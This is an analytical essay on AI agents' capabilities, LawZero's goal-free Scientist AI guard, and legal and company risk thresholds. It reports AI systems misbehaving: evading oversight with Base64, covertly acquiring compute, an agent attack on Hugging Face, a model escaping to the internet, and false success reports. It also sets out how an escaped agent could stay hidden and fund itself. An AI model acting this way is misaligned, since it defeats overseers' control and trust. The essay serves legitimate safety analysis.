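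The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes forced the shop to close for three days. A person would probably notice such mistakes quickly and learn from them.

Both trials date from May 2026 or earlier, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. There is also no human result to compare with the $0, and many people would struggle to turn a profit in four days, even starting with $5,000. But the results fit METR's broader finding that agents do well when they can make a small change, see at once whether it helped, and try again. Running a shop gives slower feedback, since it may take weeks to find out whether an order was a good idea.

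The length of a task is no longer much of an obstacle for agents when feedback is quick. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different language without seeing its source code. Agents can now complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks. Several other gaps remain, with different causes.

### Goals that outlast a session

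An agent with a timer and a file can already keep an assigned goal for months. There is much less evidence that agents keep a final goal nobody gave them. The July agents' shared aims ended with their runs, and models that researchers left without a task often took up a new subject when they started again.

Agents wouldn't need better memory to keep a final goal that came from training. The goal would reappear in every session, just as a person still loves music after forgetting last week's concert. The Claude models that mislabelled refusals to protect them didn't need to remember having done so before.

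This gap therefore comes mainly from how developers train agents. They reward agents for finishing the tasks people give them, and have little commercial reason to reward agents for pursuing goals of their own. Training could still produce such goals by accident, and short sessions would make them harder to notice. An agent that spends ten minutes on a user's spreadsheet has little opportunity to show how it would act over a year.

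### Learning on the job

A new employee gradually learns which colleagues to ask and which shortcuts cause trouble, but a model ordinarily stops learning in this way when its training ends. After that, new experience has to reach it as text, either in the current session or in notes from earlier ones. METR's six runs of each task are independent, so an agent that fails the first five starts the sixth without having learned anything from them.

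Notes make up for part of this. They work better for facts, such as which password opens which system, than for skills. The July agents made good use of messages others had left. But someone who has negotiated with suppliers for ten years couldn't pass on the whole ability in a memo, and an AI shopkeeper would have the same difficulty.

METR's comparison with newcomers is indirect evidence of how much experience is worth. Professionals who know a project can be several times faster than the contractors whose times define the horizon, and an agent that starts each session afresh never gains that advantage. The gap is partly an engineering problem that better notes and longer sessions would reduce, but it also depends on what developers permit. A developer can train a model further on records of its own work, but the developer decides when to do so and what to reward. If an agent could retrain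 itself, humans would no longer control those decisions.

### Weeks without a serious mistake

To stay hidden for weeks, an agent would have to keep its logins working and set up copies of itself on other machines in case it lost one, without leaving traces in bills or network records. If it had a 1% chance each hour of making a mistake that gave it away, its chance of lasting two weeks would be about 3%. With an hourly chance of 0.1%, that would rise to about 71%. Lack of reliability could therefore remain a strong barrier for years and then disappear within a few generations of models.

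Unreliability is a much weaker barrier when failure has no consequences. An agent with a 23% chance of completing a 64-hour task would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 93% of the time. GPT-5's results suggest that real attempts are less independent, because a model may fail at the same task every time. But an attacker can try many companies and needs to break into only one.

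Agents are unreliable partly because they lack ability, as in the shop's scheduling. Some of the unreliability comes from engineering, because researchers also give agents ambiguous requests and faulty tools, which is why Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards. Training contributes too, because an agent that has learned to appear successful will sometimes report that it finished a job when it failed, and the next step will then rely on that false report.

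### Judgement that no program can score

METR's researcher inside Anthropic described 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's oversight. Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at telling them apart, though with only 32 items, a model with some real skill could also score near chance. The agents' own attempts were also unimpressive. They tried to hide text from other AI models by writing it in Base64, a standard encoding that those models can read as easily as ordinary English, and they gave excuses that contradicted each other.

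More recent tests show similar weaknesses in research. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved training speed by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour, so people would have been cheaper at that budget. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

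The main obstacle seems to be training. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score thousands of attempts quickly, and nobody can do that for a choice of research direction that takes a year to prove right or wrong. The gap is narrowing anyway. METR rated the best test designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". AI companies are working hard to close the rest of the gap because customers would pay a great deal for an agent with good judgement.

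Poor judgement limits what an AI can do alone, but a person can supply the missing judgement, as the spies who used Claude in 2025 did. This limit therefore protects much better against an AI that plans a takeover by itself than against a person who uses one as a weapon.

### Paying for its own computers

An agent that escaped its developer would need machines to run on, and eventually money or a continuing supply of stolen access. The $5,000 trial suggests that earning money honestly is still difficult. Taking computing power from an employer is easier. METR found that agents inside the four companies could obtain about as much computing power as the employees they worked for, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual inspection. Employees often give agents all of their own permissions to avoid approving every step. At Anthropic, the researcher estimated that an agent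 could have set up enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model without being noticed.

To run such a copy independently, the agent would also need the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to the weights, so an agent would have to deceive or persuade at least one of them. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta. An agent built on a model whose weights are already public wouldn't have this problem.

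Some of the remaining obstacles are missing permissions, which people can grant. If an owner gives an agent a bank card and tells it to renew its own server each month, the agent can keep paying for it as long as the card works.

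## A proposal to build powerful AI without goals

Developers choose what an agent may do and what its training rewards, so they could also choose to build a powerful AI that isn't an agent. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, aims to build one. Karnofsky's tool AI would have left out the step that carries out a plan, whereas Bengio wants to train a system that has no goals for what happens after it answers.

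Bengio believes that current training methods produce goals by accident. Models learn to imitate people, who want things such as their own survival, and then learn to give answers that people reward. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he describes that year's misbehaving agents as coordinating towards goals nobody had specified.

### Many theories, one probability

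Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call the proposed system Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. Another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Each theory gets a weight:

weight ∝ 2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

Here L is the length of the theory in bits, and the last term is the probability of the data if the theory is true. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival must make the data 1,024 times as probable to get the same weight. The system then averages the theories' predictions according to their weights. There are too many theories to list, so a neural network learns to approximate the average.

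The same calculation can guard against harmful actions by another AI. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm, and a program blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and the website agent proposes deleting a folder to free disk space. Given that a billing program opened the folder last week, Scientist AI evaluates three theories about what the folder contains.

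| Theory | Starting weight | Chance that the billing program would open the folder | Weight after the evidence | Chance of serious harm from deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files nobody needs | 8 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Copies of records kept elsewhere | 2 | 20% | 25% | 4% |
| The only copy of customers' orders | 1 | 40% | 25% | 80% |

Multiplying the starting weights by the chances in the next column gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which are 50%, 25% and 25% of the total. The estimated chance of harm is 0.5 × 0% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.25 × 80% = 21%, so the guard blocks the deletion. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have predicted no harm. If the agent offered to copy the folder first, the chances of harm might fall to 0%, 0.4% and 2%. The estimate would then be 0.6%, and the guard would allow the deletion.

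Limiting the risk of each action isn't enough, because small risks add up. If a guard approved 1,000 independent actions with a 0.6% chance of harm each, at least one would almost certainly do harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore add a limit for the whole deployment, but they leave open how to set the limit on each action so that the total stays within it. They also treat blocking an action as the cautious choice, which works when the action is deleting a folder but not when an agent is halfway through landing a plane.

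### Why the predictor should want nothing

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, a wide range of possible actions, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would only estimate probabilities and would have no goals. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to pursue a plan over time.

The design tries to keep goals out in two main ways, one of which is to separate facts from claims. A story in which a computer begs not to be switched off would enter the training data as something an author wrote. An ordinary language model learns to produce such pleas, whereas Scientist AI would learn to explain why people write them. This could help with the problem Anthropic suspected in its blackmail tests, where Claude seemed to be continuing a dramatic story.

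The training would also never reward the system for the effects of its answers. Training a chatbot on users' ratings rewards it for pleasing them, which encourages flattery. Scientist AI's training would score only how well its probabilities fit a fixed body of data. The system could still predict what would happen if someone read its answer, but its training would not reward it for preferring one outcome to another.

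The 2026 paper turns this into a mathematical bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training scores, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls this chance "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The proof takes only a few lines, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on those conditions.

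To show why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guard for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require the guard to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). The theorem doesn't assume independence, though, and the mistakes could easily share a cause. A predictor that wrongly classified flattery as harmless might make all of them. If 1% of predictors made this error, R would be at least about 1%, even though none of them had a hidden goal.

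Nobody can currently calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R was small. The argument gives good reason to expect fewer accidental goals than in a system trained on results, but it doesn't provide a measured level of safety.

### What LawZero had built by late 2026

As of late November 2026, LawZero had published much more theory than evidence from working systems. Its research page listed its 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI. In the experiment, researchers altered a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The result matters for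 safety because a model might use such signals to detect that it is in training, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

The July 2026 safety case also leaves empirical testing to future work. It specifies what software for separating facts from claims must achieve but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that month that LawZero had roughly 40 staff and hadn't settled on a product. Its immediate goal was to build a guard that could be attached to existing models. Nvidia then donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would help it train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring magazine piece from November, gives 2027 as the expected date for the first working products.

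The first guard may have goals of its own, even though the proposal is to build AI without them. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues intended to start by adapting an existing language model and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. They wanted to train from scratch partly because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up human-like goals. A useful early guard would therefore show that checking actions works, but not that anyone can build a powerful system without goals.

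An adapted model may also give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose it puts the chance of snow at 30%, and the chance of a road closure at 90% with snow and 10% without. Its overall chance of a closure should be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%. If it gives 50% when asked directly, its answer depends on whether the question is split into cases, and an agent could learn to describe its plans in whichever way gives the lower estimate of harm. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests frontier models for this kind of consistency and cites earlier work in which language models broke even simpler rules of probability.

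The guard also has to understand the plans of the agent it watches. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying the guard should be "at least as smart" as that agent. LawZero had not reached the training scale of the leading models, and Bengio hoped a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for it. The proposal's success therefore depends partly on companies that are building agents.

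### Dividing the work or limiting the combination

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task and limited resources, instead of a single powerful agent. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop and test new services. Together they could do nearly everything a general agent could, including automating AI research, without any one system having broad long-term goals.

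Drexler's services can have goals, unlike Scientist AI. Their safety comes from giving each service a narrow goal and a short task. A translation service that must finish one document with a fixed amount of computing has no reason to acquire more resources. People could also have one service check another's work, although this fails if the services make the same mistakes or cooperate against their users.

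The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for this view. OpenAI gave each agent a separate, bounded task, yet about 1,200 of them pooled their work. Drexler could fairly reply that these were general models with large budgets and training in teamwork, not specialised services. But the case shows that assigning separate tasks won't stop systems from working together if they can communicate and have something to gain from it.

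Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, took a more restrictive position in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre says the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these can still be very useful. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only on the road. Aguirre would use limits on computing power and stricter legal liability to prevent systems with all three, at least until people could show that such systems were controllable.

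Autonomy in Aguirre's sense doesn't require the system to have chosen its own final goal. An agent that spends months carrying out its owner's order could have all three properties. Aguirre's proposal therefore covers many dangers that the prerequisite claim leaves out. It would also forbid much of what AI companies want to sell, which makes it harder to adopt than a guard.

### Why companies might prefer agents

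The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools even if everyone agreed tools were safer. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it. An agent can act without that step, so a company that uses one can work faster and pay fewer people. The advantage is greatest where seconds matter, as in trading or defending a network.

Branwen also thought that agents would become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its actions can also choose what to look up, which experiment to run, what data to learn from and when to stop thinking. A doctor who can order a blood test will usually diagnose better than one who has to work from a fixed set of notes. So an agent might outperform a tool even when the customer only wants an answer.

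The products of 2026 largely support the prediction about demand. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, with a focus on computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and professional work. OpenAI and Meta also sold assistants that worked around the clock. Customers evidently wanted systems that could do jobs as well as advise on them.

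Specialised products also sold, but companies often built them from general models. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* describes a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for research and writing. On 120 legal assignments, this version met every requirement without a material invented claim 20.8% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the ordinary model. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson technical report* says that a team of no more than three dozen people adapted Qwen models, whose weights are public, in three months. Drexler was right that customers would want specialised services, but the general systems that companies adapt to provide them remain available for other uses.

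Tools haven't disappeared, though. Thomson Reuters uses its model to review documents, and a lawyer still has to check work that fails at least one requirement four times out of five. Chatbots that mainly answer questions also remain popular. Branwen's argument explains why companies add autonomy where it is profitable, but the market of 2026 doesn't show that agents will replace tools everywhere. As agents become more reliable, there will be less reason to keep a person at each step.

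Bengio and colleagues accept that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They also argue that science needs fewer agents than people assume, because Scientist AI could work out which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories and leave people to run it. This approach would help least where experiments are so quick that an agent could run hundreds before a person had read the first result.

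A guard avoids some of the competitive pressure, since a company can add one to an agent instead of giving the agent up. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, which gives customers a financial reason to want a guard. But a guard still costs money and slows the agent down. If an equally capable model has to check every action, the checks could cost as much as the agent, and companies would be tempted to check only the actions that looked risky.

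### Putting the predictor in a loop

Someone can still supply a goal to a predictor built without any. Like Bostrom's oracle, the predictor would become part of an agent if a program kept asking it what a skilled agent would do next and carried out each answer. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility, and in their 2026 paper they also accept that a system built around the predictor may be an agent even though the predictor isn't.

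If the predictor were given the website agent's job, it might accurately answer that a skilled agent would disable the maintenance script, and the program would then do so. The system would again act on the instrumental goal, even though nobody had trained the predictor to pursue any goal.

LawZero's answer is to put the decisions in ordinary code that people can inspect, and to have the guard check each proposed action. This improves on an agent whose aims are hidden in a trained network, because a reviewer can see what goal the program supplies and where the checks occur. But the reviewer needs access to the code, and its owner has to keep the checks in place. Someone with a copy of the predictor could write a new loop without the checks.

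### Forecasts that change what happens

A predictor can also influence the world without being in a loop. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers hear a forecast of 5%. If they hear 90%, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are accurate once the customers have heard them. Bengio and colleagues write the condition for such a forecast roughly as:

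q = P(the event happens | the system releases the forecast q)

In this example, q can be 0.05 or 0.9. Rewarding a system only for accuracy would not favor the forecast that saves the bank. A system that optimized its accuracy over many years might choose whichever forecasts made the world easier to predict. In other cases, no forecast satisfies the condition. A warning of a traffic jam may send drivers elsewhere and leave the road clear, while a forecast of a clear road attracts enough drivers to block it.

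The 2025 proposal is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The predictor then can't gain accuracy by influencing events, but its answer may become wrong once people read it. A second copy can estimate whether releasing the answer would do harm and, if so, withhold it. The 2026 version lets the surrounding program choose between accurate forecasts using a rule that people have written and audited. For the bank, the rule could be to release whichever forecast leads to less harm.

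That works when people agree on what counts as harm. If forecasting either candidate's victory would help that candidate win an election, choosing a forecast means choosing a winner, and it may be best to say nothing. Someone still has to make this choice, and the design makes them responsible for it.

Keeping consequences out of training permanently is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between versions of the predictor based on results after release, although later training data may include records of what happened. A company under commercial pressure might still keep the versions whose forecasts customers liked best. It would then be selecting for effects on customers, even if its training code contained no reference to them.

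### What a guard could stop

If LawZero's design works, it could remove the danger of a powerful system picking up final goals during training and pursuing them against people's wishes. Under the strict definition of spontaneous goal pursuit, the prerequisite claim treats such goals as essential to dangerous AI. But the guard may be most immediately useful against agents that don't have them. The July agents were mostly trying to pass a test. A guard that estimated the chance of unauthorised damage could justifiably have blocked their commands against Hugging Face, whatever their motives. OpenAI would have had to turn the guard on, though, and it had left its usual monitoring off for those tests.

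Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio accepts that even a safe method could be misused, and wants strong governance alongside it. The 2025 proposal lists weapons design and election propaganda among the possible misuses of Scientist AI, while the 2026 safety case leaves misuse out of its scope. A guard could refuse to answer a would-be poisoner, as a commercial chatbot might today, but the spies who used Claude in 2025 would have had no reason to install one. Without a guard, an honest and accurate predictor would help a poisoner more than a model that sometimes makes things up.

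## What the answer means for the urgency of safety work

LawZero's first working products may arrive in 2027, and a full Scientist AI would take longer. Whether that is soon enough depends on when AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe. Someone who accepts that dangerous AI must pursue goals of its own can conclude that the danger is some way off, because today's agents still work mostly on goals that people give them.

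### Five years of work and two arrival dates

Invented numbers can illustrate how much more time that conclusion allows for safety work. Suppose the work takes five years, highly capable agents with assigned goals arrive in one year, and self-directed systems, which pursue goals spontaneously, arrive in six. A planner is 80% confident that only the self-directed systems are dangerous, which leaves a 20% chance that the earlier agents are dangerous too.

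If the work starts now, it finishes in year 5. That is in time if only self-directed systems are dangerous, but four years late if the earlier agents are too, so the average delay is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 years. If the planner waits until self-directed systems exist, the work finishes in year 11, which is five years late in the first case and ten years late in the second. The average delay is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 years.

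The table gives the average delay in years for other levels of confidence.

| Confidence that only self-directed systems are dangerous | Start now | Start in one year | Start when self-directed systems exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 1 | 6 |
| 95% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Even a planner who is certain of the claim gains only one spare year, because the work takes five years. The claim matters more if self-directed systems are further away. If they arrive in 20 years, a planner who is certain can wait 15 years and still finish on time. But a planner who is 80% confident would finish 3.8 years late on average after the same wait, because there is a 20% chance that the danger began in year 1.

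An average delay also understates the stakes, because nobody can undo a catastrophe. Suppose each year of danger without protection carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. At 80% confidence and with the original dates, starting now leaves a total risk of about 7%, while waiting for self-directed systems leaves about 46%.

### Work on the wrong systems

The best reason to wait is that early work may address systems nobody ends up building. Anthropic's chat-based safety training is a small example, because it prepared the Claude 4 models poorly for using tools.

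If there is a 30% chance that work started now proves useless and has to begin again in year 6, the average delay rises from 0.8 years to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.36 years, still well below 6. If the work were certain to fail, the delay would be 6 years, the same as from waiting.

Two further drawbacks of starting now could reverse the result. The money and people might do more good elsewhere, especially if the work is very likely to fail. A failed first attempt could also slow the second, because funders lose patience or researchers keep using a method that doesn't work. If failure adds five years to the later work, waiting is better when the chance of failure exceeds about 51%. If it adds two years, the threshold is about 72%.

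A short wait is easier to defend than a long one. If another year of watching agents would cut the chance of failure from 30% to 20%, starting in year 1 would give an average delay of 2 years, which is shorter than 2.36 years. But this comparison assumes that researchers who start now can't change course when they get the same information, though they usually can.

### What the laws cover

Lawmakers have also had to decide which systems to prepare for. The text of California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

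- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An oracle that advises a poisoner could meet the first condition. The second condition requires the model to act unsupervised but not to have chosen its goal, so it would cover an agent that a thief started and left alone. On a plain reading, it doesn't cover an attack that people supervise closely. The spies who used Claude in 2025 approved each break-in, so even a version of their campaign that caused a billion dollars in damage might fall outside this part of the definition. If so, the law puts too much weight on autonomy here, though it still doesn't require the model to have a goal of its own.

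New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms. The bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Under both laws, such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The model's purpose matters only in that it must be trying to defeat the monitoring, whether to pass a test or to survive.

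Both laws also count a loss of control that causes death or injury, but neither defines the term. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to follow as a way to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter lists capabilities, such as evading oversight, separately from tendencies, such as "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking", and says either may be a source of risk. Companies that follow the code therefore have to consider a model's aims, but they can't ignore its capabilities because its aims seem harmless.

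The code also commits companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. If a company's tiers cover self-directed systems, it would break that commitment by waiting for such systems to appear before thinking about them.

### Company thresholds

The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are almost entirely about ability. A model reaches the second tier if it does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection. One example is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so", which covers a model that would never do it unprompted. A third-tier model can operate alone for long periods and acquire resources while people actively try to stop it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects they may change substantially.

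For cyberattacks, the top tier includes a model that can devise and carry out a new strategy against a well-defended target "given only a high-level desired goal". Under this definition, someone else supplies the goal.

OpenAI's older policy for its most serious risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, also requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, even if the company never plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach that threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already begun rewriting the policy, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August.

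Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up research, whether the company has observed the speed-up or expects it. The threshold applies regardless of the AI's goals.

| Rule | What it mainly depends on | Role of the system's own aims |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York: help with weapons | Capability | None |
| California and New York: unsupervised attack or crime | Conduct | None |
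| California and New York: evading control | Conduct | None |
| European Commission: loss of control | Whether people can still direct, modify or stop the model | One possible cause |
| OpenAI: loss-of-control tiers | Capability | None |
| OpenAI: Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Capability | None |
| Anthropic: AI-accelerated progress | Observed or expected pace of research | None |

None of these rules makes spontaneous goal pursuit a condition. This is only modest evidence against the prerequisite claim, because legislators and companies also prefer rules they can apply. A tester can measure whether a model can break into a server, and can check the logs to see whether it did. Identifying a model's goal is difficult even when researchers know which goal to look for, as the maze experiment showed.

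### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, without any finding that the model had chosen its own goals. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its new safety requirements slow releases. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

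OpenAI had also halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model in training used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access on 20 September. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what current models had done. A company that sets a threshold in this way has to prepare before the dangerous system exists, and the calculation supports doing so.

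METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

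If both kinds of system in the illustration arrived in half the time, self-directed ones would come in year 3, and even safety work that started now would be 2.5 years late on average. If safety work also went twice as fast, the delay would shrink to 0.4 years. But AI may speed up safety work less than other work, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and working out what a trained model is trying to do is poorly specified.

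Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend could lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic thinks this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that it could happen before most institutions are ready.

### Cotra's six months

The most urgent forecast came from Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In late August 2026, she expected that leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her argument at length.

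Cotra thinks a takeover could follow if the agents drew newer models into the group and weakened the company's security and monitoring, but this isn't a forecast of one within six months. She treats motive separately from ability, and thinks another jump in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could make them try hard to keep such a deployment running.

The ability part of this scenario fits METR's earlier warning that robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. The motive part is more speculative because it extrapolates from one incident, in which the agents' shared aims ended with their runs. But the scenario doesn't require the agents to have a final goal. Agents that kept a hidden deployment only to cheat on future tests would still be hard to remove, and each new set of tests would give them a reason to maintain it.

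80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* gives a much wider range, suggesting that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Both estimates are judgements, not measurements. The difference between one year and ten matters far more for planning than whether the system chose its goal.

### A request for brakes

An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nearly 1,400 people from AI companies eventually signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. As Willison quotes it, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers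 urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories think the world lacks such tools. If the tools take three years to build, a government that requests them only once it wants a slowdown will have to wait three years for that slowdown. Building them early doesn't commit anyone to using them, so the signatories' request makes sense even to someone who thinks a slowdown will probably be unnecessary.

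The signatories turned to government because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many leading developers think a slowdown may be needed, but no company can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework.

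By December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing a limit. Altman and Brockman argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would also rely partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text, which Pachocki concedes is hard to compare between companies.

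### Reasons to think there is more time

Events in 2026 give some support to LeCun's view that engineers notice problems and fix them. After discovering the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the model's weights, moved its training off the live internet, and later withheld another model that behaved badly in tests. If AI systems keep failing in visible and limited ways, developers can learn from each failure and design better safety measures than they could for imagined systems. This is a serious argument against committing heavily to any single theory of what advanced AI will want. It is a weaker argument for delaying safety work, because it depends on developers noticing failures in time, and the July attack went on for days before OpenAI noticed it.

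Mathew Ingram, in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*, points out that OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails for the test, which limits what the attack shows about ordinary products. But the removal of guardrails is no reason to think an AI must choose its own goals to be dangerous.

Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists lawsuits, regulation, old software and political opposition among the reasons AI will spread slowly even if models improve quickly. These are good reasons to expect the economy to change more slowly. Slow adoption also makes some takeovers less likely, because an AI can more easily seize power in a society that already depends on it. But people who want to use AI for hacking or poisoning don't have to wait for the rest of society to adopt it.

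Suppose the arguments for less urgency are right and agents with assigned goals become dangerous only in year 5. Safety work that starts now would then be on time in every case, while work that waits for systems that choose their own goals would still be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 years late on average. These arguments therefore support starting with less hurry much better than they support waiting for such systems.

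Other critics think the proposed remedy is worse than the risk. Some investors dismiss talk of a slowdown as the leading companies' attempt to capture regulation, according to Platformer. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), would rather open up AI self-improvement to as many people as possible, because a leading company that keeps its best model for its own research gains a dangerous amount of power. Howard's concern is reasonable, and it applies to any pacing scheme that lets the leaders keep working in private. But sharing powerful models widely gives them to people who want to do harm. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that doomsday cults and nihilistic individuals already want to destroy humanity, and that a sufficiently capable AI will probably give them the means unless people take precautions.

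### Which work to start first

Someone who accepts that AI must pursue goals of its own to cause a catastrophe should give priority to studying what goals models form and how training produces them. Safeguards against misuse would still prevent crime, but on this view they would not help prevent a catastrophe.

If people can cause a catastrophe with an AI that has no goals of its own, safeguards against misuse become urgent, including filters, customer vetting and protection of model weights. Noahpinion also mentions better security around biology laboratories, which would help against an attacker whose AI has no filters.

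Because agents with assigned goals can be dangerous, developers need to train them to respect limits and contain them when training fails. Training should not reward an agent more for cheating than for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its research systems, or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This tests whether the barriers hold, which is useful to know regardless of the agents' goals.

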